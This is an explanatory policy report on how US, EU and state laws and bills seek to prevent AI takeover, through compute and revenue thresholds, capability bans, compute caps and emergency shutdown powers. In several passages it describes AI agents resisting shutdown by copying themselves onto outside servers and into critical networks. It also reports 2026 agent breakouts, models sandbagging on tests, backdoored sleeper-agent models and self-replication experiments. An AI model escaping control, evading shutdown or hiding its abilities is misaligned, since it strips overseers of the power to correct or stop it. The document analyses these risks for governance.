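# Laws to limit dangerous AI and monitor AI companies as a response to takeover risk

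## Takeover risk and the case for legal limits set in advance

Laws to limit dangerous AI restrict what companies may do with the most capable AI systems, or give outsiders the means to check on those companies. Legislators write these laws to prevent several kinds of disaster, including biological weapons attacks and large cyberattacks. The most extreme is takeover, in which AI systems, or a few people using them, gain control over society that nobody else can reverse.

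Political interest in legal limits on AI has come and gone quickly. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the start of this interest to 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, when OpenAI itself argued for licensing powerful models and governments met in Britain for an AI Safety Summit. Interest then faded, and the second Trump administration set out to remove AI rules. Interest revived in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. In the following months, AI agents (programs that work for long stretches without a person supervising them) escaped their developers' control and broke into other organisations' systems.

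### Two kinds of takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over decisions or resources, and people cannot take that control back. For example, a company might run many copies of a model as agents on its own machines, and the agents might pursue a goal that their developers did not intend. Because being shut down would interfere with that goal, the agents could exploit software flaws to copy themselves onto outside servers, and from there get into the networks behind banking, electricity and communications. Eventually, people could remove the agents only by switching off systems that human lives depend on. Nobody has seen this happen, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that a group of agents could take control of "the entire internet" within six to twelve months, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

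In a takeover by people using AI, a person or small group uses AI to seize or keep power unlawfully, and the models may do exactly what their users tell them. Anyone who plans a coup today needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and each of them can refuse or talk to a journalist. Suppose instead that a head of government has sole use of models that can do most of that work. AI agents watch the opposition, run the ministries and operate the weapons, and when a court orders the leader to step down, few people remain whose refusal would matter. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) centres its argument on this loss of human refusal.

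Most legal texts use a related term, "loss of control". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models describes this as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). The International AI Safety Report's definition also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveyed such definitions and found no common one.

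The term "loss of control" is both wider and narrower than takeover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI gaining it. But a model that obeys a usurper is still under control, so a law that names only loss of control doesn't cover takeover by people. The US state bills that CSIS compared add a further limit by defining catastrophe with high thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. A bloodless takeover might reach neither threshold until it was complete.

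### Why a model can be dangerous before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Laws usually define it by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Companies that train these models are called frontier developers, and many laws put the heaviest duties on those whose revenue exceeds a set amount. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release.

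Consumer law mostly takes effect when a product reaches the market, which is late for a frontier model. Once training ends, the developer can use the model on the company's own code and computers, including for research towards the next model. Anyone inside the company who plans to misuse it also has access. The best-known breach of 2026, at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, began during an internal OpenAI test with an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A rule that applied only at release would not have covered that test. Some recent proposals start earlier for this reason. Amodei's outline for legislation of 30 November 2026, described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally.

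### What ordinary law can and cannot do

Courts can already punish a break-in and make a company pay for an injury. In a negligence suit, the claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused actual damage as a result. Product liability requires the claimant to prove less, but there must still be a defect and an injured person, and American courts have not settled how far software counts as a product. Computer-crime law requires a guilty mind. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorisation. If an AI agent does this against its developer's wishes, a prosecutor may find no person who had the required intent.

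All of these work mainly after the harm is done. The prospect of a judgment makes companies more careful, and that may be enough when a company can pay for the damage. Takeover is different because a developer can't lose more than it owns, and no payment would restore the control people had lost. A court can sometimes forbid an act in advance, but only if someone brings it evidence of imminent harm, and outsiders rarely know what a developer is running on its own machines.

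Export control is a partial exception. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the federal government used it to block non-US citizens' access to two Anthropic models before any disaster had occurred. But export control governs who may receive a technology, not what AI agents do inside the company that built them.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of superintelligence and legal personality, points out that licensing, liability and sanctions all presume that the law can be enforced. Since this is true even of licensing, which sets rules in advance, a preventive law can work only if it takes effect while people can still enforce it.

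### The timing argument

Governments usually legislate after a catastrophe. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, cite the Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress created in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and the Dodd-Frank Act, which followed the financial crisis. Both responses came late, but the country was still able to make them. Mark and Scher doubt that a country could still respond once misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from those their developers intended, surpass general human intelligence.

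Rapid AI progress makes the delay more serious. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. By several recent estimates, time horizons are doubling about every four months. In "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?" (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires success on 80% of attempts.

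Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the House of Representatives, would take effect only after 18 months. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this delay the bill's biggest problem. If horizons doubled every four months, they would grow about 23-fold in that time. A model with a horizon of 16 hours when the bill passed would have successors with a horizon of some 360 hours, or nine working weeks, when the duties began.

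The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 6.2 | about 70 times |
| 4 months | 4.5 | about 23 times |
| 196 days | 2.8 | about 7 times |

These figures depend on a trend that may not last, and METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks also come mostly from software work. A model that can handle jobs 23 times as long isn't 23 times as likely to escape its developer. The arithmetic supports a more modest claim, that by the time the duties take effect they will apply to models very different from those legislators considered. The phase-in period also starts only at enactment, so if a bill with the same period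 were signed in July 2027, its duties would take effect in January 2029. If an agency must then write detailed rules, Mark and Scher expect its procedures to lag further behind.

### The case against early rules

Critics reply that a rule written early may target the wrong thing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and finds that its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. A company can formally meet such requirements without making anyone safer.

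The AI Kill Switch Act shows how easily a bill can miss its target. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill covers systems that an operator offers to others and counts only incidents outside structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast points out, but the breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model. Legislators also change their minds quickly about what to target. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included a shutdown requirement, and CSIS found by June 2026 that the newer state bills had dropped it. A month later, Lieu and Moran brought the idea to Congress.

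Another drawback is that the rules could slow developers who would have done no harm. Amodei wants binding limits but rejects a pause, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and because he expects the technology to bring great benefits.

How much burden is acceptable depends on how likely takeover is, and experts disagree widely about that. Amodei said in 2025 that he saw a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). In the same report, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the companies' course to Russian roulette. Surveys give lower figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) asked AI researchers how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe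 disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. For *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), AI specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) debated the danger for months. The median estimate for extinction through AI by 2100 was 3% among the specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

These numbers come from different questions, and none of them measures the risk of takeover alone. Both surveys also predate the models of 2026. The numbers are best read as a record of disagreement, which matters more for some rules than for others. Somebody who accepts the superforecasters' figure might still support testing and incident reports, which are fairly cheap, but would probably oppose a permanent ban. The wrong-target objection is strongest against detailed technical duties, and much weaker against a general power to inspect or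 stop a model.

### Bans, triggers and standby powers

Rules prepared in advance take three forms. One is a ban, which applies at all times, whatever the tests show. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. A ban works without anyone having to spot an emergency, but its drafters must define a technology that does not yet exist.

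Other rules apply only once a specified condition is met. This is usually a capability trigger, which requires a developer to add protections or withhold a model once a test shows that the model can do a certain thing. This avoids burdening weaker models, but it makes the rule depend on the quality of the test.

A standby power is one that the legislature grants now and an official uses only in a stated emergency. Under a draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in October 2026, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, CNA reports. Such a power burdens developers little until somebody invokes it. But an official must learn of the danger in time and be willing to act, possibly against a company on which the government itself relies. A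 bill can combine standby powers with standing duties. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, before its standing duties take effect.

Any such law must specify whom it covers, what it forbids or requires, how breaches would be detected, and what happens after one. The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies must keep the ability to shut these systems down and must report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Companies that defy an emergency order face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Detection looks like the weak point, since the department would depend largely on companies to report themselves, and 15 days is a long time when agents are loose on a network.

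### Where the law stands in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety. California's law has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than these state laws. The largest developers have signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for them to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Besides the Kill Switch Act and the proposed ban, Congress is considering three broad proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt (displace) stronger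 state laws, Hashim and colleagues report. As of 4 December Congress had enacted none of them. Democrats take over both chambers in January, with majorities that *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. President Trump, who prefers that the industry police itself, can veto what they pass. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), calls both the scope and the timing of any new law uncertain.

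## Which developers and models the rules cover

Legislators want to cover the models that could do catastrophic harm, but nobody can measure that danger directly, especially before a model exists. They therefore define coverage by something easier to measure, such as the amount of computation used in training, the cost of training, the company's revenue or the model's score on a test. This choice matters a great deal because developers who aren't covered have none of the duties the law imposes.

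### What each test stands in for

Training compute is the most common criterion. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a developer can calculate the amount before training starts, when the model can't yet be tested. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend the measure on these grounds, but only as a first filter for identifying which models regulators should examine more closely.

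The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer may argue against the presumption. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses the same threshold for its pause on advanced AI development, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. California's SB 53 sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. New York and Illinois use the same threshold as California, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also uses 10^26.

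The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets its threshold in dollars instead, at $100 million of computing valued at the current U.S. market price for cloud services. The amount of computing needed to reach the threshold therefore changes with prices. If an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, somewhat below California's threshold. If the rent fell to $1, the same money would buy 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and the bill would cover fewer models without any amendment.

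Revenue indicates whether a developer can afford to comply and, loosely, how many people its models reach. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, and New York's amended law uses the same figure. The Kill Switch Act also uses that figure but counts only revenue from the covered system, which makes the test much narrower. The FRONTIER Act combines revenue with spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, and has a higher tier for the largest companies. In one section of a draft statute, Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House, instead sets a threshold of 25 million American users a month, averaged over a year.

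A test of measured capability tracks the danger most closely, but it is hard to word. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, applied the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill they introduced covers a system that "exceeds" human ability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The summary's wording would cover a model exactly as good as people at most work, but the bill's would not. With a capability test, somebody also has to evaluate every model to find out which ones the law covers, so drafters usually need a simpler screen to decide which models to test.

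| Law or bill | Test for the model | Test for the company | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 operations | None | European Commission, which can also designate single models |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Above 10^26 operations | Large: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion in 36 months. Very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Commerce Department, upwards only |
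| AI Kill Switch Act | Computing worth more than $100 million | At least $500 million in yearly revenue from the system, which the company must offer to others | Department of Homeland Security, every year |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | At least 10^25 operations for the pause, capability for the ban | None | Head of a new AI department, every year |

### A model between two lines

A developer can estimate the computation for a training run by multiplying three numbers. Parameters are the adjustable values inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. That gives

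training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for these only the active parameters count. Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risk, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's pause would apply to it. Neither California nor the FRONTIER Act would count it as a frontier model. Under the price assumptions above, training it would cost about $25 million in computing, a quarter of the Kill Switch Act's threshold. Reaching 10^26 operations would take 5.6 times as much computation.

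### How capable models slip through

The formula describes pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow this with a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems repeatedly and training strengthens whatever led to success. As a result, outsiders who know a model's size and its training data can no longer estimate its total computation with much confidence. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count the computation used in reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning is not a loophole in itself. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more or much less ability than one used for pre-training, so two models with the same total can differ widely in what they can do.

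The computation a model uses when it runs doesn't count towards any of these training thresholds. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that its o1 model's results kept improving as the model spent longer on each problem. A company could let the copy it uses for its own research work far longer on each problem than the copy it sells, and the law would still treat the two as the same model.

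Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, creates another gap. The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a well-documented case. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, which came close to o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. It also trained six smaller models from other companies on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help, and these models gained much of R1's reasoning ability.

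Whether a law covers a distilled model, which is trained on another model's outputs, depends on which computation the law counts. The FRONTIER Act counts the computation used for the original training run and any later modification of that model. It does not mention the computation used to produce training examples with a different model. The AI Act's recitals include the computation used to generate synthetic data, but a developer who collects another company's outputs may not know how much computation produced them.

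Efficiency gains weaken every fixed threshold, even if nobody tries to evade it. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is equivalent to a 2.8-fold reduction each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei guessed a factor of about 4 a year.

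In the example above, at the central estimate, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with 1.8 × 10^25 operations after about 20 months. At the ends of the interval, it would take 12 or 35 months.

These estimates deserve some caution because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is very different from measuring dangerous abilities. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, also found that much of the gain came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly than the headline rate. If that pattern holds, the danger of somebody building a frontier-level model on a small budget will come later than the simple arithmetic implies, though the budget required would still fall over time.

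Thresholds can also cover too many models. As computation gets cheaper, ordinary commercial models cross a line that legislators drew for exceptional ones, and regulators spend their time on products that raise little concern. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations by June 2025.

For takeover risk, the most serious gap in the rules is their coverage of models that a company never sells. A developer with billions in revenue from an older model could run a much stronger one internally, and the Kill Switch Act would not cover the stronger model because no customer uses it or pays for it. The AI Act also mostly applies only once a developer places a model on the European market.

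A revenue test can similarly leave out a well-funded laboratory with no products. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced at the outset that it would sell nothing until it had built safe superintelligence. The discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026 would have excluded such a company entirely because, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, a developer needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer. A month later, Obernolte's FRONTIER Act dropped that condition for frontier developers in general but kept it for large developers, which have heavier duties.

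Someone planning to seize power with AI doesn't need customers either. A government could have a model built for its own use, and that model would bring in no revenue. The FRONTIER Act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that laws should cover a whole company once it does enough frontier research, rather than cover models that have a particular property. Their suggested triggers include yearly spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as a possible figure.

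Supporters of regulating AI at the company level argue that whether a powerful model causes harm depends partly on how well the company guards it, who may use it internally and what staff do when they notice something odd. Company-level rules would also cover research methods and unreleased models, and a developer could not escape them by keeping each training run just below a threshold. Small companies would know in advance that the rules did not apply to them, even if one of their models turned out to be unusually capable.

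That last advantage is also the source of the main objection. DeepSeek reported a cost of about $5.6 million for V3's final training run. Its total spending was certainly higher, since that figure excludes earlier research and the purchase of chips, but the case shows that a developer can build a strong model without being one of the biggest spenders. A spending test would also miss a group that steals a model or downloads a published one. Supporters can answer that the most capable models at any given time have come from companies with enormous budgets, and that new dangers will probably appear there first. This seems right for an AI takeover that begins inside a leading laboratory, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because a model a year or two behind the frontier may be good enough for that.

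A company could also try to stay under a revenue threshold by moving its training runs into a subsidiary with no revenue, so most drafts add up the figures for affiliates. The FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or stands in the corresponding relation to it. A literal reading would leave out a parent that owns its subsidiary directly. A court might well read the definition more broadly, but the Kill Switch Act avoids the problem by covering any entity that controls the other, with or without an intermediary.

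Legislators have started to combine the approaches. The FRONTIER Act's spending test is close to the one Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind, but it applies only to companies that have also trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. A company that spent $20 billion on many smaller models would not be covered. Making either condition sufficient would close that gap, but it would also cover some companies whose models pose little danger.

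### Keeping a threshold close to its purpose

Lawyers have met this difficulty in other fields. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (Institute for Law & AI, 2024) describes rules that rely on a proxy to serve some underlying purpose, and become useless or harmful when the proxy stops tracking that purpose. The name comes from AI safety research, where "misspecification" means giving a system a target that differs from what its designers want. Careless drafting or an unforeseen change in technology can cause the failure.

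In October 2022, for example, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing performance and the speed of data transfer between them. Nvidia then sold the A800 and H800, which were similar to its restricted chips but had lower transfer speeds. A year later, the department dropped transfer speed from the test so that the restrictions covered these chips too.

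Changing a threshold fixed in a federal statute takes an act of Congress, so most AI laws provide an easier way to change it. Yearly revision is the quickest in theory. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security must update the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The bill lists factors to consider, including the burden on small businesses and the models' abilities in cyberattack and weapons development, but doesn't limit how much the secretary may change the definitions. A secretary could extend them to the unreleased models the bill doesn't currently cover, or could narrow them to cover almost no one if he or she disliked the law.

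The FRONTIER Act gives its official much less discretion. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could only raise them. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. These limits protect smaller developers from an agency that wants to widen its own reach. However, the bill also directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower a compute threshold. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that the computation needed for a given performance falls between 3-fold and 28-fold over two years, but the Under Secretary could respond only by declining to raise the threshold.

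Other drafters leave the decision to elected legislators. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would let the Energy Secretary replace its 10^26 definition by rule, but only with the approval of Congress, according to Congress Docket. Under the June 2026 House draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would make yearly recommendations from 2028. California has a similar arrangement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Leaving the decision to legislators makes it harder for one hostile official to gut a law. But a recommendation has no effect until the legislature votes, and the models may have changed again by then.

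Expert designation removes the need for a single correct compute threshold. The European Commission can declare that a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, data, benchmark results and number of users, among other things. This could cover a distilled model, or one like DeepSeek's, without extending the same duties to every developer of similar size. The drawbacks are that companies can't be sure from a calculation alone whether a model is covered, and the regulator has more work because it must justify each decision. Designation also depends on evidence. If a company kept a model to itself, the panel would have no user numbers or published benchmark scores to examine, and would learn of the model only if the company or one of its employees disclosed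 it.

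## Bans on capabilities and kinds of development

The strictest rule a law can impose on those it covers is a ban on building a certain kind of system, whatever precautions they take. American law already has bans like this. The federal biological weapons statute makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, but allows protective, research and other peaceful purposes. A ban on an AI capability also needs to define what is prohibited and what is allowed, and both are harder to define for AI.

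### What a ban must specify

A law can ban developing, possessing or distributing an AI system, or using it in certain ways. A ban on use alone would let a company build the system and keep it on its own machines. A ban on development applies earlier, but developers often learn what a model can do only during or after training. Drafters therefore have to decide whether the offence is starting the training run, finishing it, or keeping the model after a test shows that it has the forbidden ability.

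Criminal laws also state what the offender must have known or intended. Suppose a company's researchers estimate in writing that the next training run has a 10% chance of producing a forbidden ability, the company goes ahead, and the model has that ability. If the law punishes only people who act knowingly, the managers probably go free, because they expected the model not to have it. If recklessness is enough, a prosecutor must show that they consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and the estimate is good evidence of that. This gives companies a reason not to make such estimates, although American courts can treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it.

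How a prosecutor would prove a breach depends on whether the ban covers what a model does or what it is able to do. An agent that copies itself to an outside server leaves traces in logs, but an ability may go undetected until somebody tests for it. Even then, a model may score below its real ability because the testers prompted it badly or because it has learned to underperform in tests.

Research exceptions are hard to draft because safety researchers sometimes build what a ban would forbid. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to write safe code until a cue appeared and then to insert flaws, to test whether standard safety training would remove this behavior. It mostly did not. A ban on deceptive models with no research exception would have outlawed the experiment, but a loose exception would let any developer avoid the ban by calling its work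 research.

A defence exception creates a different danger, because a government with the only lawful copy of a forbidden system would be well placed to misuse it. Drafters can also create such an exception by accident. American courts presume that the word "person" in a statute doesn't include the federal government, so drafters who want a ban to bind the Pentagon have to write that into the law.

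### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the Senate version of this bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times reports that several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the bill. Both versions were still in committee in November.

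The permanent ban would cover developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The sponsors' press release, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as a system that either "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any such system.

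Another of the bill's prohibitions could affect companies much sooner. It bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar has said the bill also targets recursive self-improvement. Some of these characteristics, read literally, describe products already on sale. Most chatbots can deceive a person when asked to play a liar in a game, and coding agents can edit the instructions and tools they work with. Which products the ban covers would depend heavily on how narrowly the department and the courts interpret the characteristics.

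The pause on advanced development would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased, according to The Standard. The ban on modifications would also cover repairs, so unless the law made an exception, a developer who found that a released model was helping users design a pathogen couldn't retrain it to refuse.

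The length of the pause is also hard to predict. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau issued its central mortgage rules in January 2013. If the department took as long to issue its rules, frontier training would stop for two and a half years. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty, or shorten it by pushing through minimal rules. After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment.

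Tom's Guide reports that company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison. Recklessness is a sensible standard for something nobody has yet built, since few developers would admit they expected to succeed. But recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and the definition is so open that managers could plausibly say they never thought they were close to breaking the law.

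### A hard case for the definition

The bill's first definition depends only on performance, so it covers a model that outperforms experts in most fields even if the model has never tried to escape its developer's control and seems unable to. But in remarks excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence as AI so powerful that it goes beyond human capabilities "to control it or turn it off". The model would be lawful under that description.

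Other definitions would also treat this model differently. S. 2938, the 2025 Senate bill, refers to long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance, according to Congress Docket. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition in *Superintelligence* (2014) is much stricter, requiring an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

| Definition | What it depends on | Does it cover the model? |
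|---|---|---|
| The Act, first definition | Performance above humans across most domains | Yes |
| The Act, second definition | Ability to destroy or disempower humanity | Only if its skills are sufficient for that |
| Casar's spoken description | People cannot control it or turn it off | No |
| S. 2938 | Superhuman performance and long autonomous operation | Probably only if it can work alone for long periods |
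| Bostrom | Performance far above humans in virtually all domains | Probably not |

A model that surpassed human experts at computer security and persuasion would probably be able to escape, which is a reason to ban it even if it has done nothing wrong. A developer could try to remove those skills, but somebody else might restore them. The early summary by Sanders and Casar also covered systems that "can easily be modified" to show the forbidden capabilities, but the definition in their later press release omits that phrase.

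A legal test of the model's motives would be no safer, because nobody can yet verify how a model would behave in situations its testers didn't create. An obedient superhuman model is also what someone planning a coup would want. The broad definition is therefore easier to defend as protection against takeover by people than against takeover by AI.

The ban's main weakness is that "human" in its definition of superintelligence could mean an average adult, a typical professional or the best living specialist. Suppose the department lists 20 fields, and a model beats typical professionals in 12 of them and leading specialists in 7. If the comparison is with professionals, the model is ahead in 60% of fields, so it counts as a superintelligence and its developer may have committed a crime. The ban doesn't apply if the comparison is with specialists, because the model is ahead in only 35%. The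 department would also have to choose the list of fields, which could change the result just as easily. Common Dreams reports that President Trump has added to the confusion by announcing that government documents will say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

### Narrower prohibitions

The campaign group ControlAI wants to ban specific dangerous abilities as well as superintelligence. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2024), its plan for preventing superintelligence for 20 years, includes bans on AI systems that can break out of the environment their developers run them in, on unauthorised replication, and on AI systems that autonomously improve other AI systems. A court could apply these bans without deciding how intelligent a system was.

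A ban would still have to define replication. In *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024), Pan and colleagues tested whether two openly available models could copy themselves when given software tools. Meta's Llama 3.1 produced a separate working copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in 90%. But the researchers had told the models to copy themselves and had made the model files available on the same machine, so neither model had to get past any security. ControlAI's proposal refers to "unauthorised" replication, which is the kind that matters for takeover risk.

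Banning the ability to break out would have very different effects from banning the act. The breakouts of 2026 make it hard to argue that the leading models lack this ability altogether, so a ban on systems that have it might force developers to withdraw or weaken models already in use. A ban on the act would disrupt much less, but prosecutors could use it only after an agent had broken out.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines leaves such choices to governments. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, with more than 200 prominent signatories. It asks governments to agree on international limits, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It suggests bans on mass surveillance, unauthorised self-replication and AI control of nuclear weapons, but doesn't commit its signatories to a particular list. That probably made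 signatures easier to collect, but it leaves all the drafting problems above unsolved.

The bans already in force under the EU's AI Act mostly address harms other than takeover. The Act prohibits harmful manipulation, social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition at work and in schools, with some exceptions. Its limits on police use of live facial recognition are the most relevant to political control. The Act bans companies and authorities from selling or using these systems, but largely exempts research before release and excludes systems made solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

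### Caps on computation

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes that governments prohibit training any AI system with more than 10^27 operations, or running one at more than 10^20 operations a second. He wants to limit computation so that enforcement doesn't depend on measuring what a system can do. He expects systems above these limits to be highly autonomous, general and intelligent, and considers that combination too dangerous to build until people know how to control it.

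If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier example, the caps work out as follows:

training: 10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^12 chip-seconds, or 100,000 chips for about 290 days;

running: 10^20 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 250,000 chips at once.

The cap on running a system fills the gap left by laws that count only training, but the law would have to define what counts as one system. A thousand copies using 250 chips each would together reach the limit. If the law counted each copy separately, a company could run many thousands of them as a workforce and stay far below the limit.

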